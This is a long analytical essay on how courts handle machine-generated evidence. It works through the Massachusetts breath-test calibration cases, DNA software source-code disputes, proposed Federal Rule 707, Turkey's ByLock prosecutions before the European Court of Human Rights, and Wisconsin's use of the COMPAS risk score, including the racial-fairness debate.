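In October 2013 police stopped Lindsey Hallinan at a checkpoint in Beverly, Massachusetts, and a newer Alcotest gave a reading of 0.23%. Her lawyer told her the case was unwinnable. The next month she admitted facts sufficient for a finding of guilt, and the judge put her on probation and took away her licence for two years.

According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's decision in *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023), the state police Office of Alcohol Testing, which certified the machines, had no written calibration procedure until September 2014 and had a policy of not disclosing worksheets from failed calibrations. When a judge hearing a group challenge ordered the office to produce every worksheet, it supplied 1,976, of which only 11 recorded failures, and withheld 432 more that also recorded failures.

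The judge, unaware of this, ruled in February 2017 that results from before the written procedure were presumptively unreliable. Prosecutors could still use a result if they showed that the machine that produced it had been properly calibrated. To do that, they began calling the office's scientists, who had seldom needed to testify about routine breath tests because the courts accepted their paperwork. At one such hearing in August, a judge found that the office had not disclosed the machine's failed calibrations. At about the same time, a freedom of information request produced far more worksheets than the office had given the court.

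A state investigation found that the head of the office had insisted on removing failed worksheets from the material it disclosed. She explained that no driver had used a machine until it passed, so the earlier failures proved nothing. Her argument has some logic, but a defence expert would want to know how often a machine had failed before relying on the one time it passed.

The ruling covered about 27,000 people with test results from June 2011 to April 2019. They can ask to reopen their cases without each proving the misconduct, and prosecutors cannot use the old results at a retrial. Public defenders had wanted the court to dismiss all the cases because retrying them would be unmanageable, but prosecutors opposed this, according to Insurance Journal's *Massachusetts High Court to Weigh Fate of 27,000 Drunk Driving Cases* (2022).

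The court chose a middle course. According to the Boston Bar Association's *Breath Test Litigation Update*, someone who pleaded guilty must still show a reasonable probability that they would not have done so had they known of the misconduct. Not every defendant can show this. In the Massachusetts Appeals Court's *Commonwealth vs. D.H* (2025), a driver who had pleaded guilty in 2017 relied on *Hallinan* and lost.

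The 27,000 figure therefore shows how many cases the misconduct affected, not how many innocent people the courts convicted. Hallinan herself had slurred speech, admitted to three drinks and could not complete any of the roadside sobriety tests. Prosecutors can still try to prove impairment from such evidence, without the machine's result.

### Why groups succeeded where single drivers could not

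Hallinan lost at first because she could not connect the misconduct to her own test. She had not asked for the machine's records in 2013, and she was not among the 599 defendants whose cases the courts had combined. To find the problem on her own, she would have had to pay an expert and persuade a judge to order the release of records her lawyer had no reason to think existed. Few people would do that over a two-year loss of licence, especially after a reading nearly three times the limit.

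By combining their cases, the defendants could share the cost of experts. They could also demand the records of every machine instead of one, which made a pattern visible. Once the courts had paused thousands of other cases, the prosecution needed an answer too. The 555 sub-postmasters who sued the Post Office had some of the same advantages.

Being a large group was not enough, though, because the office misled the group as easily as it had misled individual lawyers. The 2017 ruling that made prosecutors prove a machine's calibration was sound was probably more important. When prosecutors tried to prove this, the office's scientists had to testify. English law presumes that a computer worked, so prosecutors there have less reason to risk such testimony.

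### Evidence that lasts a few minutes

Nobody in these cases could check a reading by retesting the same breath. The Alcotest blows each sample out of the chamber before it takes the next, and the driver leaves with a printout. The body also removes alcohol, typically at about 0.015 percentage points an hour, so a driver at 0.082% might be at 0.067% an hour later. New Jersey lets drivers arrange an independent test, but someone under arrest at two in the morning has to find a person to do it before the alcohol leaves their body.

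In *California v. Trombetta* (1984), drivers argued that the police should have preserved their breath samples, which was technically possible. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument, holding that the Constitution requires the state to preserve evidence only if its value to the defence was apparent before it was destroyed and the defendant could not reasonably obtain comparable evidence elsewhere. The Court thought California's testing procedures were accurate enough that a preserved sample would seldom help a driver. It added that drivers could inspect the machine and its calibration records, look for sources of interference and cross-examine the officer. Four years later, in *Arizona v. Youngblood*, the Court held that the loss of potentially useful evidence violates due process only if the police acted in bad faith.

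The reasoning in *Trombetta* is sensible if the calibration records are complete. In Massachusetts the records were incomplete, and by the time anyone found out, drivers had neither a breath sample nor the records the Court had treated as a substitute for it.

### Trade secrets and DNA software

A DNA sample may survive for retesting, but the software that interprets it can be secret. Crime laboratories use this software when a sample contains DNA from several people. It calculates a likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed data if the suspect contributed to the mixture divided by the probability if an unrelated person did. A ratio of one million means that the data are a million times more probable if the suspect contributed, not that the odds of guilt are a million to one.

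The result depends on how the program models missing or faint DNA, so two programs can disagree. In a New York murder case against Oral Hillary, a program called TrueAllele gave an inconclusive result, while another, STRmix, linked him to the sample. A judge excluded the STRmix result in 2016, and Hillary was later acquitted.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court considered whether Corey Pickett, who was accused of murder, could examine TrueAllele's source code before the trial judge ruled on the program's reliability. The developer, Cybergenetics, argued that the code was a trade secret that competitors could exploit. It also argued that access was unnecessary because of validation studies, which compare a program's results with samples of known origin. The company had offered an inspection, but the defence considered its restrictions unworkable.

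The court ordered access to the code and related documents under a protective order, which limits who can see the material and what they can do with it. Those limits largely address the fear that competitors would exploit the code. The court also relied on *Chun* and noted that people examining other DNA programs had found faults their developers had missed.

Reviewing source code takes time even when the defence has access to it. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, and someone who read ten lines an hour would need 17,000 hours, or more than eight working years. A defence team would have to focus on the parts most likely to matter. Many defendants could not afford even that, so MacKenzie (2026), in *AI Across the Criminal Justice System*, suggests that courts consider appointing experts for them.

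Moore and colleagues reject the trade-secret argument throughout criminal justice, including for risk scores. They write that secret software may be acceptable for recommending films, but that governments should require transparency when they buy software for the courts. They think publishing the code is not always necessary or sufficient. In their view, the defence needs a clear account of the program's methods, and independent researchers need to be able to test it. The adjustment that both software firms missed in *Chun* supports their view that publishing the code may not be enough.

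### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party that calls an expert witness in an American federal court to show that the expert's methods are reliable. It is less clear what happens if nobody calls an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the rules, gives the example of a facial recognition match presented by someone who pressed a button and does not know how the system works.

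The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has proposed Rule 707, which would apply the reliability tests of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The public could comment until February 2026.

Most commenters thought the draft's term "machine-generated evidence" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation objected that, taken literally, it would include any computer printout (WLF 2026). Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reported that Roth proposed "computer-generated conclusions" instead. The American Bar Association thought the whole rule was redundant because existing rules on experts already covered the problem. Others thought it was premature, but the American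 Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

Some critics also feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without an expert. Roth answered that current law already lets them.

The committee's redraft addresses several of these points. It covers only "artificial intelligence" and requires reasonable notice to the other side. An expert must ordinarily explain how the system works, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies. Under the accompanying note, judges should consider whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system, which would give a defendant in Pickett's position a further argument.

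Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 might do little for drivers. An earlier version, quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, exempted "basic scientific instruments", which prosecutors could have applied to breath machines. The redraft drops that exemption but defines artificial intelligence as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. A machine that applies a fixed formula to a measurement may fall outside that definition. Most drink-driving cases are also heard in state courts, where the rule would apply only if states adopted it.

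On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the redraft for comment yet. It wanted technology experts to examine the text first and help it decide whether a rule was needed. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported in August that the committee planned a small conference on the draft that autumn. No version can take effect until more than three years after May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

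## The ByLock convictions in Turkey

After the failed coup of July 2016, if computer records showed that a defendant had used a messaging app called ByLock, Turkish courts inferred that he belonged to an armed terrorist organisation and shared its aims. This is a much larger conclusion than courts draw from a breath reading in an American drink-driving case, where the reading can settle how much alcohol was in the driver's body and the prosecution need not prove what the driver was thinking. The Turkish authorities identified around 100,000 ByLock users, but later accepted that thousands of people on their list had never used the app. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held that even real use did not prove everything the crime required.

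The coup attempt killed more than 250 people. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Muslim cleric who lived in the United States and died in 2024. His movement, which denies involvement, had run schools and other institutions in Turkey for decades. The Turkish authorities call it FETÖ/PDY and regard it as a terrorist organisation, but the first final court ruling that it was one came in March 2017, about a year after ByLock shut down.

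### From a server to a list of names

ByLock appeared in the main app stores in early 2014 and offered encrypted messages, calls and email. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), users could not search for each other by name and had to exchange usernames or codes before they could talk. The app did not ask for a phone number or an email address, so an account did not directly identify its owner.

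In early 2016 the Turkish intelligence agency, MİT, gained access to ByLock's main server in Lithuania and kept its method secret. It obtained a database with 215,092 registrations and about 17 million messages. Investigators then connected this material to people in four steps:

1. They identified nine internet addresses that the server had used.
2. They searched Turkish phone and internet companies' traffic records for connections to those nine addresses.
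3. They matched each connection to a mobile or broadband subscriber, and so to a name.
4. Where they could, they also matched the subscriber to a numbered account in the ByLock database.

The second and third steps can go wrong. Mobile operators often let many customers share one public internet address, so a correct match depends on further details, such as the exact time. A record of a connection doesn't show which app on the phone made it. From November 2014, ByLock blocked many Turkish addresses, which pushed users towards services that hide where a connection comes from. After that, the traffic records revealed users only when those services briefly failed.

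The official number of ByLock users fell from 215,000 in 2016 to 122,000 and then 102,000 in 2017, and finally to about 90,500, according to the Arrested Lawyers Initiative (2021), a campaign group. Much of the first drop may be because one person can register several times. But defendants complained that different versions of the user list contained different names, and the courts did not explain why.

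### How using an app came to prove intent

Membership of an armed terrorist organisation carries five to ten years in prison under Article 314 of the Turkish criminal code. The prosecution has to show that the accused had a continuing link to the organisation's hierarchy, knew of the organisation's criminal purpose and specifically intended to achieve it.

Turkey's highest criminal court, the Court of Cassation, ruled twice in 2017 that ByLock was a network exclusively for the organisation's members. The court therefore held that if someone was proven to have joined ByLock on the organisation's instructions and used it to communicate secretly, this would be evidence of a connection with the organisation. Lower courts adopted this conclusion but did not separately check whether a defendant had joined on instructions. They treated the dates and number of connections as enough, even if no messages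 had been found.

The evidence tying ByLock to the movement was substantial. Gülen's private secretary had one of the earliest accounts. Of 8,723 people charged with belonging to the movement's secret network in the police, 5,922 had used the app. MİT decrypted about 15 million messages and reported that almost all concerned the movement's business.

These figures are weaker evidence about an individual user. If 68% of suspected police members used ByLock, that does not mean 68% of ByLock users were members, let alone that they knew of a plan to use violence. The 17 million messages average about 80 per registration, but a few busy users can write most of them, and some people sent hardly any.

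The Court of Cassation had itself described the movement as having seven layers. It accepted that people in the bottom two, such as donors and school staff, might not know of any violent purpose and could have a defence of mistake. Some suspects said that ByLock had spread to those layers. A list of users could not show whether someone was a plotter or a teacher who thought he had joined a religious charity.

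### The phones that connected by themselves

The list also included people who had never opened ByLock. The Verge Today's *Turkey overthrow attempt coup bylock app* describes how Tuncay Beşikçi, a digital forensics expert, examined the phones and internet records of people who denied using it. He, a lawyer and another expert persuaded prosecutors to set up a technical team in Ankara. They found that other apps had silently connected phones to ByLock's servers. One pointed towards Mecca and another showed prayer times. The best known, Mor Beyin ("Purple Brain"), offered prayer times and music.

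In the phone companies' records, such a connection could look like real use of ByLock. The people who installed these apps were probably more religious than average, so a police officer who checked their background might have found no reason to doubt the match.

On 27 December 2017 the Ankara prosecutors announced that 11,480 phone numbers had connected in this way. The chief prosecutor, Yüksel Kocaman, blamed a Gülenist software developer who had since fled. According to the official account in Daily Sabah's *FETÖ installed ByLock on 11,480 smartphones without user permission* (2017), the purpose was to hide real users among innocent ones. Kocaman said he would ask the courts to release about 1,000 prisoners if there was no other evidence against them.

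Some left prison within a day. Hürriyet Daily News' *First releases made in ByLock cases, many others expected to follow* reported the release of 11 people in the province of Afyonkarahisar and one in Istanbul. Emre İper, an accountant at the newspaper Cumhuriyet, was also on the corrected list. According to Bianet (2017), he had by then spent 266 days in custody, despite two expert reports in his favour. There seems to be no published total for the time the group spent in detention or out of work. Police were arresting people over ByLock by early September 2016, so the first of them could have waited almost 16 months for the correction. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Four people falsely accused by Turkish gov't of ByLock use committed suicide* reported that, according to the human rights campaigner Ömer Faruk Gergerlioğlu, at least four of the 11,480 had killed themselves.

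Prosecutors removed all 11,480 numbers from the list, but this did not acquit anyone. According to Cumhuriyet's *Course of trials will alter following ByLock statement from Chief Prosecution*, investigators were to reassess each person's case using the other evidence in the file. Someone who also had an account at a bank linked to the movement might still face trial.

The correction removed about 11% of the 102,000 people then listed. The share of listed people who were innocent was probably at least that high, because the 11% covers only one cause of false connections and excludes any innocent people who did use ByLock.

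The Court of Cassation later gave some protection against this kind of mistake. In April 2019 it overturned a conviction because investigators had traffic records but had not found the defendant's ByLock account number, so the connection could have been accidental. Defendants could no longer rely on that argument if investigators had found their account.

### The case against Yüksel Yalçınkaya

Yüksel Yalçınkaya taught at a state school in Kayseri. Police arrested him on 6 September 2016, the day after a report on 147 dismissed teachers named him as a ByLock user. The report did not explain what this was based on. A later report gave his account number and classed him as an "orange" user, without explaining what the colour meant.

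Yalçınkaya's trial took one hearing, on 21 March 2017. The main evidence was that police report and a one-page table that listed his name, his phone number and a date. The court also relied on two lesser points. He had paid about €1,000 into Bank Asya, which the authorities linked to the movement, after Gülen allegedly asked supporters to help it. He had also belonged to a teachers' union and an education association, both legal until the government closed them after the coup attempt. He denied using ByLock and said he had opened the bank account to receive pay for a school project. The court sentenced him to six years and three months in prison.

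The appeal court obtained further evidence from an expert, who reported that Yalçınkaya's phone line had connected to a ByLock address 380 times on six dates. The court received this report in June 2017, but his lawyer got it only 18 days before the hearing in October. The expert dated the connections between August 2014 and January 2015, while the police gave 3 October 2015 as the date of the first connection. The appeal court relied on both reports. The passages that the European Court quotes from its judgment do not address the difference, which may have been a clerical error.

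Extra time would have helped the defence only a little, because the expert had compared reports and records already in the file without examining the server data. Yalçınkaya asked for the server logs, an independent check on whether anyone could have altered them, the names of his supposed contacts and the content of his messages. The appeal court had also asked the police for the messages but upheld the conviction without waiting for them.

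They arrived in October 2020, two years after the Court of Cassation had upheld the conviction. Investigators had recovered one message sent from his account, which read "Hello, I am Yüksel Yalçınkaya", and one sent to it, which read "Hello teacher". The account had six contacts and had received forwarded emails that praised the movement, encouraged fundraising and criticised the government. This evidence makes his denial hard to believe, but it also suggests that he was a marginal user, which a defence lawyer could have used at the trial.

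### The European Court's judgment

A Grand Chamber of 17 judges ruled on the case on 26 September 2023. It found no sufficient reason to doubt that Yalçınkaya had used ByLock. The phone records matched the server data, and investigators had his account number, so the Mor Beyin error did not apply. He won because of what the Turkish courts inferred from his use of the app and how they treated his attempts to dispute it.

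Under Article 7 of the Convention, nobody may be punished for something that was not a crime when they did it. The Turkish government argued that using ByLock was only evidence of membership, not the crime itself. It said that nobody could get and use the app without a link to the organisation, so a user must already have submitted to the hierarchy. The Grand Chamber replied that this reasoning was circular. Turkish law required knowledge and intent, and the courts had found neither in Yalçınkaya's own conduct. The result was "an almost automatic presumption of guilt" that he had little chance of rebutting.

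The dispute under Article 6, the right to a fair trial, was about access to the data. The government said that the raw database was unreadable without special software and contained information about more than 100,000 other people. It said that sharing the database would have endangered their privacy and other investigations, and that investigators had secured the data with a digital fingerprint, which would reveal any later change.

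The Grand Chamber accepted that there might have been good reasons to withhold the database, but no Turkish court had given Yalçınkaya those reasons, so he could not argue against them. The data's digital fingerprint could reveal only changes made after the fingerprint was taken, and he was concerned about the months before December 2016, when MİT held the data without judicial supervision. When the defence cannot test evidence itself, judges have to examine it more carefully, but the Turkish courts had not answered his requests for an independent examination. He should at least have seen his own decrypted messages before the courts decided his appeal.

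The Grand Chamber also found a violation of Article 11, which protects freedom of association. The Turkish courts had used his membership of a lawful union and a lawful association against him without identifying any violent act by him or either organisation.

Turkey had formally suspended some of its Convention obligations during the state of emergency. This suspension could not apply to Article 7, which states cannot suspend even in an emergency. The government also had not shown that the emergency made these particular restrictions on Article 6 rights necessary.

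Six judges dissented on Article 7. They thought the Turkish courts had misjudged what the evidence proved, which is a fair-trial question, and had not rewritten the crime. Only Judge Saadet Yüksel, who was elected for Turkey, also dissented on Article 6. At a retrial, a court can remedy the Article 6 violation by letting the defence examine the data, and then convict on the same reasoning as before. To comply with Article 7, it has to give up that reasoning and look for evidence of what the particular defendant knew and intended.

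### What the ruling achieved

The judgment came seven years after Yalçınkaya's arrest, a period longer than his sentence. The European Court cannot cancel a national conviction. It said the best remedy would be to reopen his case if he asked. The Kayseri court retried him, and in September 2024 it convicted him again and imposed the same sentence.

The European Court of Human Rights had also meant the judgment to help other people. Its press release, *Grand Chamber judgment Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), reports that the court called the problem systemic and told Turkey to change how its courts handled ByLock evidence. About 8,500 similar applications were already waiting. The Turkish justice minister, Yılmaz Tunç, accused the court of bias and of exceeding its powers, according to Daily Sabah's *Türkiye criticizes ECtHR for overstepping authority in FETÖ ruling*.

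Since then the European Court has decided the waiting cases in large batches. The Stockholm Center for Freedom, a monitoring group run by exiled Turkish journalists, lists them in *ECtHR faults Turkey in 947 more cases over post-coup terrorism convictions*. The court found violations for 239 applicants in July 2025, 2,420 in December 2025, 893 in June 2026 and 947 on 29 September 2026. These 4,499 applicants equal just over half the number waiting in 2023, though new applications have probably arrived since. In the September cases the government argued that the convictions also rested on bank accounts, union membership and social media posts. Kara (2026) reports in *AİHM'den 947 başvurucu için ihlâl kararı* that the court saw no reason to depart from *Yalçınkaya*.

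In *Şaban Yasak v. Türkiye* (May 2026), the Grand Chamber applied the same principle to activities linked to the movement. The Turkish courts had not established that Yasak knew of the movement's alleged criminal aims or intentionally took part in a terrorist organisation.

People who lost their jobs because of the list have waited even longer. A history lecturer in Ankara, whom the European Court calls İ.Ç., lost his post in August 2016 after his name appeared on the list. He asked a Turkish court to order disclosure of the underlying documents, and it refused without giving a reason. The European Court found in January 2026 that he had not had a fair hearing (Stockholm Center for Freedom, *European rights court rules Turkey violated lecturer's fair trial rights*).

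The successful applicants get limited redress. The largest group in September 2026, 591 people, received no compensation, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *European rights court faults Turkey for unfair trials of 591 people*. They can ask for a retrial. The court did not examine their complaints under Article 7 because it expected a retrial to follow the principles in *Yalçınkaya*. Yalçınkaya himself was convicted a second time, which is a reason to doubt that Turkish courts will follow those principles.

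Many of those who never applied to Strasbourg can no longer do so, because the European Court normally accepts a case only within a few months of the final national decision. The independent MP Mustafa Yeneroğlu has called for a law giving everyone convicted on the same grounds a right to a retrial. He also wants Turkey's Constitutional Court to reconsider its approach, according to Haberler's *Yeneroğlu, AİHM'in ByLock kararlarında 947 başvurucuya ihlal tespitini değerlendirdi* (2026).

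The latest justice ministry figures cover all prosecutions over links to the movement, not only ByLock cases. They show more than 127,000 convictions since 2016, 10,485 people still in prison and proceedings continuing against 83,404.

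## The COMPAS risk score in Wisconsin

Before a Wisconsin judge passes sentence, corrections staff may supply a report on the defendant's life and criminal record that includes a risk score from a program called COMPAS. The score estimates how likely the defendant is to commit another crime and, unlike a breath reading or a ByLock connection record, comes after the finding of guilt. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed courts to consider the score even though its developer keeps the formula secret. The court tried to make up for the secrecy by requiring written warnings.

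### From a questionnaire to a score

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its developer, Northpointe, now trades as Equivant. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes the input as 137 questions, some about matters other than crime, such as whether a parent ever went to jail and how many of the person's friends take illegal drugs. Staff answer them from the criminal file and an interview. The program then produces separate scores from 1 to 10 for general reoffending, violent reoffending and misconduct before trial. It labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

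The program compares a person's raw total with those of a "norm group" of people assessed earlier. A score of 8 means that the total falls in the eighth tenth of the group, counting from the lowest. It does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending. Corrections agencies choose the norm group with guidance from Northpointe, and their choice can change the person's risk label. For example, a man whose total is higher than 68% of one norm group and 72% of another scores 7 (medium) against the first and 8 (high) against the second.

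At a hearing in the Loomis case, a defence expert compared COMPAS to the way insurers assess drivers. An insurer can charge all young drivers more because it only needs to be right on average, but a judge has to sentence one person. Wisconsin's guidance warned that someone who is young and unemployed, had an early first arrest and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. Judges who work without software also generalise, and their private beliefs about which defendants reoffend may be less accurate than a program's predictions.

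Predicting crime serves only one purpose of a sentence. Punishment also depends on how blameworthy the person was, and the same fact can reduce blame but raise the predicted risk. Judges often treat youth as a reason for leniency. But *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the American newsroom ProPublica, found that defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a medium or high score, after controlling for previous crimes and several other factors.

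### The sentence

Prosecutors in La Crosse County believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. They charged him with five offences, including recklessly endangering safety and possessing a firearm as a felon. He denied any part in the shooting and said he had driven the car only afterwards. In a plea deal he admitted two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three but had them "read in", so the judge could still take them into account.

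The presentence report showed a high risk on all three COMPAS scales. It also contained a warning that risk scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The prosecutor nevertheless urged the judge, Scott Horne, to use them in choosing the sentence. Horne ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He imposed two consecutive sentences totalling six years in prison and five under supervision.

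Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert, David Thompson, testified that a court doesn't know how COMPAS compares a defendant with other people, or even which state those people come from. Horne answered that he would have passed the same sentence without the score. That is plausible, because he had also found the prosecution's account of the shooting more convincing than Loomis's.

### Three arguments about due process

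Loomis argued that using the score violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. He said first that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not check the score's accuracy while the formula was secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin replied that he and the judge had seen the same report, which listed 21 questions and answers about his record, such as his 12 previous arrests. The court said he could have corrected any mistakes in those answers, and could also have argued that other facts showed the scores were wrong.

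He next argued that a sentence should reflect the individual, not the average of a group. The court accepted that this would be a problem if the score decided the outcome, but thought a score could help a judge who also weighed other information. It expected judges to disregard scores that did not fit the person, as corrections staff already did. The state predicted in its guidance that staff would disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases.

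Finally, Loomis objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. Because the method was secret, the two sides could not agree on how it did so. Loomis thought that being a man might count as a risk factor, while the State said the program only compared men with other men. The court held that using sex made predictions more accurate for everyone, and that Loomis had not proved that Horne relied on sex as a factor. Loomis had not brought a claim under the equal protection clause, which can forbid sex-based rules even when statistics support them.

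*COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016), a staff notice the Wisconsin Department of Corrections issued six months before the ruling, says the state's new norm groups would compare men only with men and women only with women. This fits the State's account, but it does not rule out that sex also enters the formula elsewhere.

All seven judges upheld the sentence but limited how sentencing judges may use the score. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the determining factor in whether a person can safely live under supervision in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Permitted uses include setting the conditions of probation and diverting low-risk offenders from prison.

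It is hard to reconcile all of these. A judge who diverts low-risk defendants from prison and sends the rest there has used the score to decide who goes to prison. Horne had cited the risk assessment when he ruled out probation, but the court answered that he had given it "little or no weight".

In separate opinions, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that a judge may consider COMPAS but not rely on it, and Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's poor understanding of the program had been a significant problem. At the oral hearing, the judges had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the court refused without explanation.

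### Whether the warnings make a challenge possible

The court required every presentence report that includes a COMPAS score to state the limits on its use, along with five cautions:

1. The developer has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how the program weighs factors and calculates scores.
2. The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
3. Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as high risk.
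4. The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
5. Northpointe designed COMPAS for decisions by the corrections department about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These cautions may make a judge more sceptical, but the defendant learns nothing new from them about his own score. Every report contains the same text, so it cannot help anyone distinguish a sound score from an unsound one. The warning that the scores may be unfair to minorities also doesn't indicate how much a judge should discount them.

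A defendant can challenge wrong data. If the report lists 12 arrests and the true number is seven, he can prove the error from court records and ask for a new score. This protects him against clerical mistakes, which may well be common. But without the formula he cannot tell in advance whether the correction would change his score, so he does not know whether it is worth delaying the hearing to get a new one.

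If all the answers are correct, the defendant has much less to work with. He may suspect that the program gives too much weight to an early first arrest, but he needs the weights to show it. He can point to other facts, as the court suggested, to give the judge a reason to ignore the score, but he can't test the score that way.

Defendants at sentencing also lack most of the legal tests that help them at trial. The rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing in Wisconsin, so the court did not consider whether COMPAS would pass the usual reliability test for expert methods. The federal rules have a similar exception, so the proposed Rule 707 would not cover risk scores at sentencing either. In *Pickett*, a New Jersey court ordered access to DNA software but protected the developer's secrets by restricting who could see the code. The Wisconsin judges did not discuss that kind of compromise.

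An appeal is also difficult because the defendant must show by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor. If the judge gave other reasons and says the sentence would have been the same without the score, the score's accuracy hardly matters to the appeal. The judge may sincerely believe this but be mistaken about what influenced the decision.

The fourth caution was partly out of date when the court issued its ruling in July 2016. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections had replaced the national norm groups with local ones on 25 January, using 76,776 Wisconsin assessments for its main version of COMPAS. The rest of the caution may still have been correct, because a local norm group only shows how a person ranks among Wisconsin offenders, while a validation study checks whether higher-ranked people actually reoffend more. The new norms did not apply to earlier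 assessments, so they would not have changed Loomis's score. But even though the State was a party to the case, its highest court seems not to have known which population the program was using for comparison.

### The dispute over racial bias

In May 2016, while the Loomis case was pending, ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. In its main comparison, ProPublica followed 7,214 people for two years and treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 805 of 1,795 black defendants (45%) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%) had medium or high scores. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had low scores.

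In its *Response to ProPublica*, the developer, Equivant, argued that this comparison ignored the groups' different rates of reoffending and that a given result predicted reoffending about equally well for both races. ProPublica's own figures largely support this, since 63% of the flagged black defendants and 59% of the flagged white defendants went on to reoffend. Both calculations were correct, but ProPublica had compared false positive rates, meaning the share of non-reoffenders who were flagged (45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants), while the company was in effect comparing the share of flagged defendants who did not reoffend (37% and 41%).

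Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that no program could ordinarily have satisfied both sides. Let *p* be the proportion of a group who reoffend, *w* the wrongful share and *c* the proportion of reoffenders whom the program flags. Then

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *w*/(1 − *w*) × *c*.

If two groups have the same *w* and the same *c* but a different *p*, their false positive rates have to differ. An invented example shows this:

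| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 300 | 240 |
| Others flagged | 200 | 160 |
| Wrongful share | 200 of 500 (40%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500 (40%) | 160 of 600 (27%) |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, yet group A members who would not reoffend are 1.5 times as likely to receive one. If a better program wrongly flagged only 133 people in group A and still caught 300 reoffenders, the false positive rates would match at 27%, but the share of group A's flags that were wrong would fall to 31%. A flag would then be stronger evidence of reoffending in group A than in group B. The conflict disappears only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or, as *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes, if the program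 never produces false positives.

This explains much, but not all, of the gap in Broward County. In ProPublica's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS's overall wrongful share and the overall proportion of reoffenders it caught had applied to both groups, the equation would give false positive rates of about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. That is a gap of 16 percentage points, compared with an actual gap of 21.

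The reoffending rates are open to question because the data record arrests and charges, not crimes. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same behaviour, some of the difference between 51% and 39% is due to policing, and a program could pass either side's test and still be unfair.

The harm from unequal false positive rates depends on what a high score leads to. A person flagged by mistake may lose little if the result is drug treatment or help finding work. But if the result is a longer sentence, people who would not have reoffended serve more undeserved time in the group with the higher reoffending rate than in the other group. Chouldechova's analysis concerns this second use, which the limits in *Loomis* are supposed to prevent.

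ProPublica's data also contained a mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters had assembled the two-year sample in a way that inflated the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this hardly changes the false positive rates, so the finding about race still holds, but it does make the flags less reliable. With the overall error rates unchanged, the share of all flagged defendants who did not reoffend within two years rises from 39% to about 48%.

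### Accuracy without the secret formula

In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid compared COMPAS with people who had no particular expertise. They recruited 400 participants online and gave each of them 50 short descriptions of real Broward County defendants, with the person's age, sex, current charge and previous offences. The participants' predictions of whether each defendant would reoffend were correct 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A statistical model that used only age and the number of previous convictions was as accurate as COMPAS, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been correct for about 55% of the people in ProPublica's sample.

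The participants had an easier task than judges do, because they saw only a few relevant facts and learned after every guess whether it was right. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got almost the same result, but people did worse than the software on three other sets of data. In one of these, only 11% of defendants were rearrested for a violent crime. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, while people who received no feedback were right only 60% of the time because they kept overestimating the risk.

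The 89% is less impressive than it looks, because predicting that nobody would be violent is about as accurate. A fairer test is whether the software can rank people by risk. Lin and colleagues tested this with a different tool and fuller descriptions. The half that participants judged riskiest included 58% of the people who later returned to prison, barely better than the 50% expected by chance, while the half that the tool rated riskiest included 74%. The participants were not judges, but the result supports giving judges some kind of statistical help.

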